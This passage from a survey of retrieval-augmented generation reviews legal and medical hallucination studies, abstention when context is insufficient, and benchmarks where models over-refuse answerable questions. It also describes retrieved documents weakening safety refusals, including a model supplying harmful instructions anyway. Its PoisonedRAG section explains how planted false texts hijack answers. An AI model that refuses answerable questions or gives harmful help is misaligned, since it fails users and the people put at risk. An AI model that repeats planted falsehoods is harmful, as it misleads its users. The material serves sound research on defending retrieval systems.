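This sort of mistake is easy to make with court decisions, because judges usually describe the losing side's argument before they reject it. In another answer, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' ownership of what they created in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the decision in which the state's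 supreme court had struck it down.

Magesh and colleagues consider false descriptions of real cases potentially more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for its name, but checking the description of a real case takes much longer.

### Where the legal tools went wrong

The tools show users which documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and estimate what had gone wrong. Many errors had more than one cause:

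| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Misread or misreasoned from the sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A search can fail because two legal terms sound alike. Asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", which is a different idea. A search can also fail because the legal issue wasn't identified first. Given an exam question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved guides to dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have recognised this as a negligence question and searched for that.

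Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant documents and then misread them. Ask Practical Law AI made a similar mistake when it, too, described the "undue burden" standard for abortion as current law, even though one of the three articles it cited had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

The tools rarely accepted a user's mistake, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected the false premises in the questions. Ask Practical Law AI also seldom hallucinated on these questions, but usually because it refused to answer.

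One safeguard may have made errors harder to find. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and the researchers never saw its tool cite one in the answers they graded. But the tool repeated rules from overruled cases without any citation. The researchers suspect that it wrote the answer first, then added citations and left out the flagged cases. If so, the filter kept the claim but removed the reader's best clue that it came from an overruled case. Filtering the documents before the model reads them would avoid this, although the model would then have less information about how the law had changed.

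### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, from May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a Thomson Reuters spokesperson objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching statutes and cases. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) agreed that the comparison with LexisNexis was unfair. LexisNexis publicised the results in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

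The objection was reasonable, and once Thomson Reuters gave them access, the researchers ran the questions on Westlaw's tool in the last week of May. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that it hallucinated about twice as often as LexisNexis's tool, a worse result for Thomson Reuters than the original study's.

The company disputed the result. Mike Dahn, who was in charge of Westlaw's products, wrote that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy, based on how customers use the tool. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this with the study's 42%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and don't claim that their rates apply to everyday use, where lawyers may ask easier ones. But because the company's tests were internal,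 outsiders can't judge the questions or what counted as accurate.

The word "hallucination" was also in dispute. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, prefers "errors" or "inaccuracies", because people often take a hallucination to mean a fabrication, which is only one type of error. His concern is reasonable, because LexisNexis's promise holds only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would also meet that standard if it answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

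Emily Colbert, another Thomson Reuters executive, wrote that lawyers should never replace thorough research with either of the company's tools. In *AI on Trial*, Colbert added that customers had heard this from the start. The advice is good, but a lawyer who checks every claim and citation in a 350-word answer saves less time than she hoped.

### Later tests of legal tools

These results are more than two years old, and the models and products have changed a great deal since. *VLAIR* (2025), by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested newer tools. Vals collected about 200 research questions from law firms. In July 2025, it put them to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and practising lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing where it came from.

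The overall score was a weighted average:

score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × quality of sources + 0.1 × presentation

The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers' shorter answers left out points that the graders expected, which probably lost them some marks, but they received fewer scores of zero than the AI products.

ChatGPT, which searches the open web, was as accurate as the specialist tools, at 80%. The specialist tools scored six points higher on average for source quality because of their databases. ChatGPT cited better sources only on questions that needed the most recent information, where a fixed collection is weakest.

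Every tool except ChatGPT still had trouble identifying which law applied. Scores on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction averaged 14 points lower than scores on the others.

The biggest weakness of the Vals report is that the market leaders are missing, which Legal IT Insider noted in the headline of *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals lets companies withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Companies that do badly have a strong reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well legal AI performs as a whole. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

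The difference between the 65% accuracy of Lexis+ AI in 2024 and the 80% in the Vals report does not measure progress, because the two tests have no specialist product in common. Their questions also differed. Vals asked about ordinary work at law firms, while Magesh and colleagues looked for difficult questions. Vals also specified which jurisdiction's law the tools should search, and it concedes that this may not have fully tested their ability to find sources.

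The grading differs too. In the Vals test, a well-presented answer that gets the law wrong but cites valid sources could still earn half the marks, whereas Magesh and colleagues would count it as a hallucination.

The correct answer to a legal question can change over time. Ask Practical Law AI said that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas. The researchers marked this wrong because the appeals court there had struck down the federal ban on such people having guns. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so a grader today would probably mark the same answer correct.

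Measuring progress fairly would require asking the old and new versions the same questions and having the same graders check the responses against up-to-date answers. This is hard because the companies keep changing their products. Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing while Magesh and colleagues were testing it.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about individual mistakes. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (April 2026) discusses alleged errors by both companies' AI, including one involving a tool apparently used after August 2025. It also advises caution with the 2024 study because the products that study tested look out of date. If the allegations are right, the problem hasn't disappeared, but they can't show how common it is.

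### Three stages of a medical answer

The legal tools are closed products, so Magesh and colleagues had to infer from outside what had gone wrong. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built their own RAG system and had 18 medical experts inspect each stage. The experts made 80,502 judgements.

The system searched medical research papers, clinical guidelines, textbooks, peer-reviewed articles for clinicians and Wikipedia, so its collection was less strictly curated than a legal publisher's. The researchers used 100 questions from real patients and 100 modelled on the US medical licensing exam, each with an expert's answer divided into the statements that a good reply must contain. They ran GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with and without retrieval. Comparing each model with itself isolates the effect of retrieval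 much better than comparing Lexis+ AI with GPT-4.

Retrieval went badly. The system fetched 16 passages for each question, but only 22% of them supported, even partly, any of the statements a good answer had to include. Together, the 16 passages supported only a third of those statements. For 31% of the questions, none of the passages was relevant, which raises the separate problem of whether a model's answer will acknowledge the lack of evidence.

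The next stage was choosing among the passages. The researchers measured it in two ways:

precision = relevant passages cited ÷ all retrieved passages cited

recall = relevant passages cited ÷ relevant passages retrieved

GPT-4o had a precision of 41% and a recall of 49%. In a typical answer, it cited about two relevant passages and two or three irrelevant ones, and left out about half of the relevant passages it had been given. Llama's precision was similar, at 43%, but its recall was only 28%.

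Llama also invented some sources, even though it had real documents to cite. Of its references, 38% were not among the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not verify 77% of these. Many had made-up titles or authors.

The answers themselves were slightly worse with retrieval:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual error, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers with no factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |
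| Change in share of required statements covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

These differences are small. Six points is 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual. On the full set of exam questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%. The results are good evidence that this kind of retrieval didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did much harm to GPT-4o. Both models are now old.

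Many of the mistakes came from the model applying true statements to the wrong situation. A patient asked for the safest single dose of Advil. The model answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies used that as a standard dose, although they weren't about the safest dose. In another case, GPT-4o correctly judged a hormone level normal without retrieval, but called it abnormal after reading a passage with a reference range that didn't fit the question.

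Other mistakes began with the search. For a question about whether poison ivy spreads from person to person, the retriever found pages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama described the character. Another patient asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Without retrieval, both models described how long a person stays ill. When given passages about past epidemics, they described the length of the flu season.

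### When retrieval helped

Retrieval did help when it returned a passage supporting a required statement and the model cited that passage. In those cases, GPT-4o covered 71.7% of the statements, compared with 68.2% of the same statements without retrieval, and Llama improved from 50.5% to 56.9%. When no retrieved passage supported the statement, both models did worse than they had without retrieval, and Llama fell from 51.3% to 44.8%. Irrelevant passages seem to have distracted the models from things they would otherwise have mentioned.

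Kim and colleagues therefore tried to fix both the search and the selection of passages. In their revised system, the model first drafts an answer, which becomes the search query. This can help because a draft is likely to contain medical terms that a patient's question lacks. A second model, trained on the experts' judgements, then removes passages that look irrelevant.

The two changes helped consistently only when combined. On five sets of medical exam questions, the combination raised Llama's accuracy compared with no retrieval, for example from 52.8% to 64.8% on one set and from 67.2% to 76.2% on another. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and nothing on the other three, where it already did well. These are the best results from six settings for the number of passages, so they are somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which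 retrieval made medical answers more factual.

Retrieval seems most useful when the model can't answer a question on its own and the search can find the answer. A hospital can't assume that both are true of its patients' questions. The researchers suggest testing a system on a small set of questions before deciding whether to use retrieval.

### Testing whether a citation supports its sentence

A retriever selects passages on the same subject as the question, so a question about collateral will match both "the collateral counts as returned property" and "the collateral does not count as returned property." A relevant passage can also support a narrower claim than the one in the answer. For example, Ask Practical Law AI wrote that a dying person's last words could in theory be evidence in any type of case, but the rule it cited allows them only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases.

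Checking whether an answer is true reveals little about whether its citations are relevant. In the medical study, more than half of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were irrelevant. Its statements were accurate 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one, presumably because it could answer correctly without the passage.

The citations therefore need a test of their own, which the two studies' methods suggest:

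1. Split the answer into single claims and note which source the answer cites for each.
2. Read the cited passage and decide whether it is enough to infer the claim. Kim and colleagues' experts distinguished full support, partial support that needs outside knowledge, and no support, which includes contradiction.
3. Check whose view the passage gives, since it may report a losing argument or another court's opinion.
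4. Check that the source applies to the question. A case must still be good law in the right place, and a medical study must cover the right kind of patient.
5. Grade separately whether the claim is true.

The *Robers* citation fails at step 2, because the Court's decision contradicts the claim. The Second Life citation fails at step 3. The abortion answer from Lexis+ AI might pass both steps and fail at step 4, because the case it cited did describe the overruled standard.

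This takes a lot of expert time, so companies will want to automate it. Magesh and colleagues decided against having AI tools grade themselves, because following the right authority is so important in legal work. Kim and colleagues' results support that caution, even though they tested the easier question of whether a passage is relevant. Without special training, GPT-4o recognised 32% of the relevant passages. The small model they trained on experts' judgements recognised 66%, but about four in ten of the passages it marked as relevant were not. Newer models would probably do better, but an operator should test any automatic checker against experts' judgements before relying on it.

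Ordinary software can reliably do the simplest checks, which are confirming that a case exists and looking up whether an editor has flagged it. If the operator requires the model to quote the words it relies on, software can also confirm that those words appear in the source. This check would have exposed another of Westlaw's errors, in which the tool described a paragraph that isn't in the federal bankruptcy rules. It wouldn't have caught the *Robers* error if the tool had quoted the losing side's argument. But with a quotation beside each claim, a lawyer at least knows which page of the decision to read.

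## When the retrieved text lacks the answer: effects on abstaining and refusing

For 31% of the questions in Kim and colleagues' medical study, the search found no relevant passage. A model should then abstain because it lacks evidence. Models also refuse some requests because a helpful answer would be dangerous. Adding retrieved passages to the prompt can make some models less likely to abstain or refuse, even if nobody has tampered with the passages.

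### Relevant text and sufficient text

Suppose an employee asks the handbook assistant how many days of unused leave she can carry over to next year. The retriever finds the page on annual leave, which is relevant but doesn't contain the answer. It explains how to book time off but doesn't mention carrying it over.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, a study from Google and two American universities, made this distinction precise. With Q for the question and C for the retrieved text, or context:

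C is sufficient for Q if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C

The answer A′ only has to be the right kind of answer, such as a place if the question asks where somebody was born. It doesn't have to be true, so a page with an outdated or falsified figure still counts as sufficient. Text that contradicts itself or is ambiguous is not sufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

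People labelled whether the text in each of 115 question-and-text pairs was sufficient to answer the question, without using the correct answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, gave the same label 93% of the time, so the researchers used it to label larger sets of questions. One of these was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts. The supplied text was insufficient for 55.4% of its questions.

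Many benchmarks mark which documents contain the answer, so some researchers save work by counting any context without a marked document as insufficient. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) found in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* that 28% to 72% of such contexts contained the answer anyway. The share was highest for the best retrievers, which often found the answer in an unmarked document. A benchmark that relies on this method penalises models for correctly answering those questions.

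### How often models answered without enough evidence

Joren and colleagues told the models to answer only from the supplied text. These are the results on the 115 pairs that people had labelled:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
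| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Every model abstained at least half the time when the text was insufficient, but wrong answers were still common. Only 52 of the pairs had insufficient text, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Retrieval also made the models abstain less often than they did with no text. Their abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. A fall can be desirable, because retrieval is meant to let a model answer questions it otherwise couldn't. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and a model without recent documents has good reason to decline those. But the models gave wrong answers to some of the questions they had declined without retrieval. Joren and colleagues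 suggest that having any text to work from makes a model more confident.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no retrieved text and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient text. These percentages probably don't cover the same questions. The first seems to include the whole set, and the second only the questions for which the text was insufficient, which may be harder. On the pairs that people labelled, Gemma was wrong 34.6% of the time, about half the 66.1% rate.

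### Better searching or more abstaining

An operator can reduce wrong answers by improving the search or by making the model abstain more. Let s be the share of questions with sufficient text, e₁ the error rate on those questions, and e₂ the error rate on the rest. Then

P(wrong) = s·e₁ + (1 − s)·e₂

In the table above, s is 0.548, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall error rate was 0.548 × 3.2% + 0.452 × 36.5% ≈ 18%. About nine in ten of its errors occurred when the retrieved text was insufficient. GPT-4o's overall error rate was about 14%, with half its errors occurring when the text was sufficient and half when it was insufficient. Better searching would therefore have helped Claude much more than GPT-4o.

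In an invented example, the handbook assistant has s = 0.8, e₁ = 0.05 and e₂ = 0.4, so its error rate is 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%. The operator could improve the search, and raising s to 0.9 would reduce the error rate to 8.5%. Alternatively, the operator could leave the search alone and use abstention to cut e₂ to 0.1, which would reduce the error rate to 6%.

By this measure abstention is better, but it leaves more questions unanswered. Suppose the assistant originally answers 70 of the 200 questions with insufficient text correctly, from what it learned in training, and abstains on 50. No test can perfectly separate its good guesses from its bad ones, so suppose that preventing 60 wrong answers also prevents 40 right ones:

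| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 830 | 120 | 50 |
| Better search | 890 | 85 | 25 |
| More abstention | 790 | 60 | 150 |

Abstaining more often prevents 25 more wrong answers than improving search does, but it leaves 125 more questions unanswered. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer is more than five times as bad as no answer. A hospital would probably consider a wrong answer about a drug dose that bad, but a company might not if the question were about a meeting room.

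### Deciding when to answer

The simplest rule is to abstain whenever the retrieved text is insufficient. This would lose many correct answers, because the best models in Joren and colleagues' larger tests answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Others came from what the model had learned in training, either alone or with one missing fact supplied by the text. An operator who wants answers only from approved documents may be willing to lose these.

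For everyone else, Joren and colleagues propose combining two signals. One is a sufficiency label from a smaller model, u, which is 1 for sufficient text and 0 otherwise. The other is the answering model's own estimate, p, of the probability that its answer is right. They get p from the commercial models by asking for the two likeliest answers and the probability of each. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, then predicts whether the answer is wrong:

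log-odds of a wrong answer = w₀ + w₁p + w₂u

The weights w come from past questions with known answers. The operator sets a threshold, and the system abstains if the predicted risk is above it. A hospital could set a low threshold and accept many unanswered questions.

Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on the questions the system answered, compared with using the model's confidence alone. The maximum gain ranged from 2% to 10% across models, and the largest was for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia. The label did not improve Gemma's accuracy on MuSiQue, where the label's fitted weight was zero.

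Joren and colleagues tried to teach a small Mistral model to abstain by training it on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know". After the training, the model's abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to about 2% or less, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

Google has since used the sufficiency check to decide when to search again, as Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The system drafts an answer, and a separate check finds that the retrieved records don't cover allergies. The system then searches again for words such as "rashes". This raises s in the formula. Google reports that the system answered 90.1% of 824 test questions correctly while choosing among four document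 collections. Every question had a known answer, so the result doesn't show how often the system abstains when no document contains the answer.

### Newer models and missing answers

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025, but 300 of the questions were about features that the wiki documented only later, such as how many points of protection copper horse armour gives. Gemma 4 correctly replied that the passages listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour doesn't exist and so gives no protection. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure, because an old copy of a wiki can't show what exists today.

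They tested some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 40 combinations. Retrieving five passages once made correct abstention more common in 38 of them, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues found. The questions may explain the difference. Joren and colleagues used only questions with answers that a model could know or find, so abstaining less was often an improvement. In the Minecraft test, the passages could show a model that it lacked the fact it needed.

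Further searching undid some of this benefit. When the models could request up to two more rounds of passages, correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40 combinations, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. This is a reason for caution about systems like Google's. However, Google uses a separate check, whereas Thakur and colleagues had each model judge its own evidence. Newer and larger models were not reliably better at abstaining.

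Models find it harder to abstain at the right time than to abstain often. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and their documents, for example by removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. Models got credit only if they declined and correctly identified the defect, so their scores understate how often they abstained. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one document, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several, at 47.4%. GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3% of the defective single-document cases, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4 was very good at abstaining but often did so when it could have answered.

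The strongest models of 2026 show the same trade-off. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents that use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. Twelve of its questions lacked sufficient evidence for an answer, and each model tried each one three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only five.

On 41 answerable questions that required a map, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98.0% of the runs it answered. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of those it answered. Per 100 runs, Astra gave about 41 right answers and one wrong one, while Sol gave about 72 right and 20 wrong. When Astra abstained on questions of this general kind, it usually hadn't looked at an image, so these abstentions don't reflect a careful check of the evidence.

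*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) found a similar result in a multiple-choice test that didn't involve retrieval. When the correct option was replaced with a wrong one, eight current models abstained only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points more often. Their abstention rates with the correct option present ranged from 0% to 63%, so a model's general tendency to abstain mattered much more than whether the answer was there.

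Models can also identify the right documents and then not use them. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents for 47 scientific questions. They identified the relevant documents well, but the details of their answers came mostly from their training. They still scored higher on the official leaderboard than systems that kept closer to the documents. The automatic measure of how far the documents supported the answers may have missed some support. If it is broadly right, a high accuracy score doesn't show that a model has kept to its approved sources.

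### Harmful questions asked with and without retrieval

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether models are safer when they answer from harmless documents than when they answer from memory. It put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models. Each model answered once without documents and once with five paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. A classifier judged which answers were unsafe.

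Eight of the 11 models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, and their unsafe answers increased greatly. Few of the retrieved documents were to blame. For 94.7% of the questions, two automatic judges found no harmful answer in any of the five paragraphs. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers:

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
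|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate with retrieval was 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%. Removing every harmful document would lower it only to about 7.9%, still far above 0.3%. An and colleagues think the low rate of Gemma-7B, an apparent exception, is misleading. The model also declined 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so it may have been bad at using documents.

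### Why harmless documents might weaken refusals

An and colleagues noticed two patterns in a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when they had been given harmless documents. In some, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as drawing on a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise someone on evading pursuit. In others, it added harmful information from its own training, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

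They suspect that safety training is partly responsible. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions asked without documents. A request to summarise documents looks different, so the model may treat it as an ordinary task and try to help by drawing on everything it knows. Even one document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents generally led to more unsafe answers.

The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, because An and colleagues didn't examine what happens inside the models. They also changed the instructions when they added the documents, so the instructions may account for part of the increase. Their broad definition of harm included tailored financial advice and legal advice from someone not licensed to give it, which a bank or law firm might want its assistant to provide.

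Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated some of these causes in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents.

All five models gave unsafe answers most often when they had a document that contained the answer. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 6.4% of the harmful questions without documents and 41.3% with such a document. All these documents came from Wikipedia, which many operators would consider a reasonable source.

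When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, the rate of unsafe answers returned to roughly its original level or below for three models and stayed slightly above it for Phi-4. Only Qwen-2.5-7B showed a clear increase. In one case, it wrote that the documents didn't contain what the user wanted and then gave the harmful instructions anyway. An and colleagues' finding therefore holds for some models but not all.

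Random documents led to the fewest unsafe answers, which is evidence against a longer prompt alone weakening refusals. But many of the safe replies were abstentions. Without documents, Phi-4 refused one request because it was harmful. When given documents about gardening, it declined the same request because they didn't mention the subject. The second reply is equally harmless, but its reason would no longer apply if somebody added a document with the answer.

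Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test commercial models, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Neither their results nor An and colleagues' therefore show whether the strongest models of 2026 also refuse less with retrieval. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without documents will probably be the safest with them. That was true of Phi-4 in the newer test, but Qwen-2.5-7B fell from third safest of the five without documents to least safe when the documents contained the answer or were on the same topic.

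## False documents in a trusted collection: PoisonedRAG and ClashEval

A retrieved page can contain a false answer. Somebody may have mistyped a number, the page may be out of date, or an attacker may have planted the error. A check for insufficient evidence won't catch the error, because the page does answer the question. Whether the user gets the false answer then depends on how much the model relies on the page.

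### Honest mistakes: the ClashEval test

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, recent news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. Each model answered once from memory and once with a passage that contained the answer. The researchers then changed only the answer in the passage. They multiplied doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They made slight, significant and comical changes to names and places, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

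The table covers the cases in which either the model's memory or the passage was right, but not both:

| Model | Adopted the false passage when its memory was right | Adopted the correct passage when its memory was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

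GPT-4o and Claude Opus used correct passages equally well, but GPT-4o gave up a right answer for a false one almost twice as often.

The models accepted small errors more readily than large ones. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference answer was 30 mg. When the retrieved passage gave 45 mg, it repeated that figure, but when the passage gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. A nurse would probably also question a dose ten times too high, so the model helps least with the errors that people are also likely to miss.

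The model was also less likely to follow the passage when it was more confident in its own answer, which Wu and colleagues measured by the probability it gave to the words of that answer. For every ten percentage points of extra confidence, the chance fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject, so even a very confident model often followed the passage.

GPT-4 also followed passages more often when told to rely on them strictly than when told to use its own judgment. An operator who writes "answer only from the handbook" to prevent invented answers makes the model more likely to repeat the handbook's mistakes.

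These rates don't show how often real systems go wrong, because the researchers added far more errors than a normal collection contains. The models tested are old, but newer ones also abandoned many correct answers in the tests with corrupted search results described earlier.

### Deferring to the document or trusting memory

A model that ignored retrieved passages would never adopt a false one, but this would defeat the purpose of retrieval. Without passages, GPT-4o would have answered 46.7% of the ClashEval questions correctly, compared with 94.1% when it had correct passages. On the news questions, it would have answered 8.8% correctly instead of 97.1%. But if the model always accepted the passages, it would repeat any errors they contain.

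A rough calculation shows how the two risks compare. Let f be the share of questions for which the retrieved passage is false. With a false passage, assume GPT-4o is right only if its memory was right and it kept to its memory, which has probability 0.467 × 0.327 ≈ 0.15. Its accuracy with retrieval is then

P(right) ≈ 0.94 × (1 − f) + 0.15 × f

With one false passage in a hundred, this accuracy is about 93%. It falls to 46.7%, the accuracy of memory alone, only when about 60% of the passages are false. Deferring to the retrieved passage is therefore sensible for most collections, and the operator's job is to keep f, the share of false passages, small. Even when f is small, a model that defers can give a wrong answer about a patient's drug if the page on that drug is false.

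A model can do a little better by deferring to passages selectively. Wu and colleagues compared the probability of the model's answer from memory with that of its answer from the passage. They adjusted for models' generally greater confidence in the latter and kept whichever answer ranked higher. With both kinds of conflict weighted equally, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. It followed false passages much less often, but it rejected a correct passage for a wrong memory in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%. The method could therefore do more harm than good for a company whose documents are nearly always right. It also requires the model's word probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

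### Planted texts: the PoisonedRAG attack

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then adds texts to the collection so that the system gives that answer. In their example, the system names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The errors in ClashEval, by contrast, were unrelated to who was asking or why.

For a planted text to work, the retriever must rank it among the few passages it passes to the model, and the model must take its answer from that text. Texts that the retriever always selected, but that didn't state the false answer, worked only 3% of the time on Natural Questions.

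The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions per collection, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. These are the results with GPT-4, for an attacker who knew nothing about the retriever:

| Questions | Texts in the collection | Planted share of retrieved passages | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 96% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 100% | 93% |
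| MS MARCO (web searches) | 8,841,823 | 89% | 92% |

An automatic test counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions replies by hand, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

Five planted texts among 2.7 million were enough because the model reads only the five passages retrieved for a question, and nearly all of those were planted. A collection's size therefore gives little protection if the attacker can write the texts that best match a question. The attack worked just as well, at 94% to 100%, on the same 21-million-passage copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues had used to introduce RAG.

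The same fact makes the success rates a less surprising result about language models. A person told to answer from five passages that all named Tim Cook would probably write "Tim Cook" too. A better test of the model is what it does when true passages outnumber false ones. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, so that only about a tenth were false, 41% of the attacks on HotpotQA still succeeded.

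The attacker has to be able to add texts to the collection, but doesn't need to read it or query the model. Anyone can add text to Wikipedia, at least until another editor notices, and an employee may be able to add it to a company's collection. The attacker also has to know roughly what people will ask, but not the exact wording, since 79% to 93% of the attacks succeeded after GPT-4 had rephrased the questions.

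Ordinary testing would probably miss the attack. The Natural Questions system retrieved the planted texts for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of its answers to those questions changed. An operator who checked a sample of answers would see a system working normally, unless the sample included the attacked question.

The planted texts only have to state something false, whereas the web form and the email that misled Salesforce's and Microsoft's agents contained instructions. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) describes a detector that caught every planted instruction in its tests but had more trouble with edits that changed a fact inside an existing document. Such edits are understandably harder to detect, since a page with one altered number reads like any other.

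### More realistic collections and agents

The PoisonedRAG attack works much better when the false texts outnumber the true ones among the retrieved passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) claims that the attack is effective only in that case. That is too strong, because 41% of the attacks on HotpotQA succeeded when only about a tenth of the 50 retrieved passages were false.

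*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard sets of questions and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard sets but significantly worse on the expanded ones. The published success rates therefore partly reflect the choice of test and may not carry over to a real collection.

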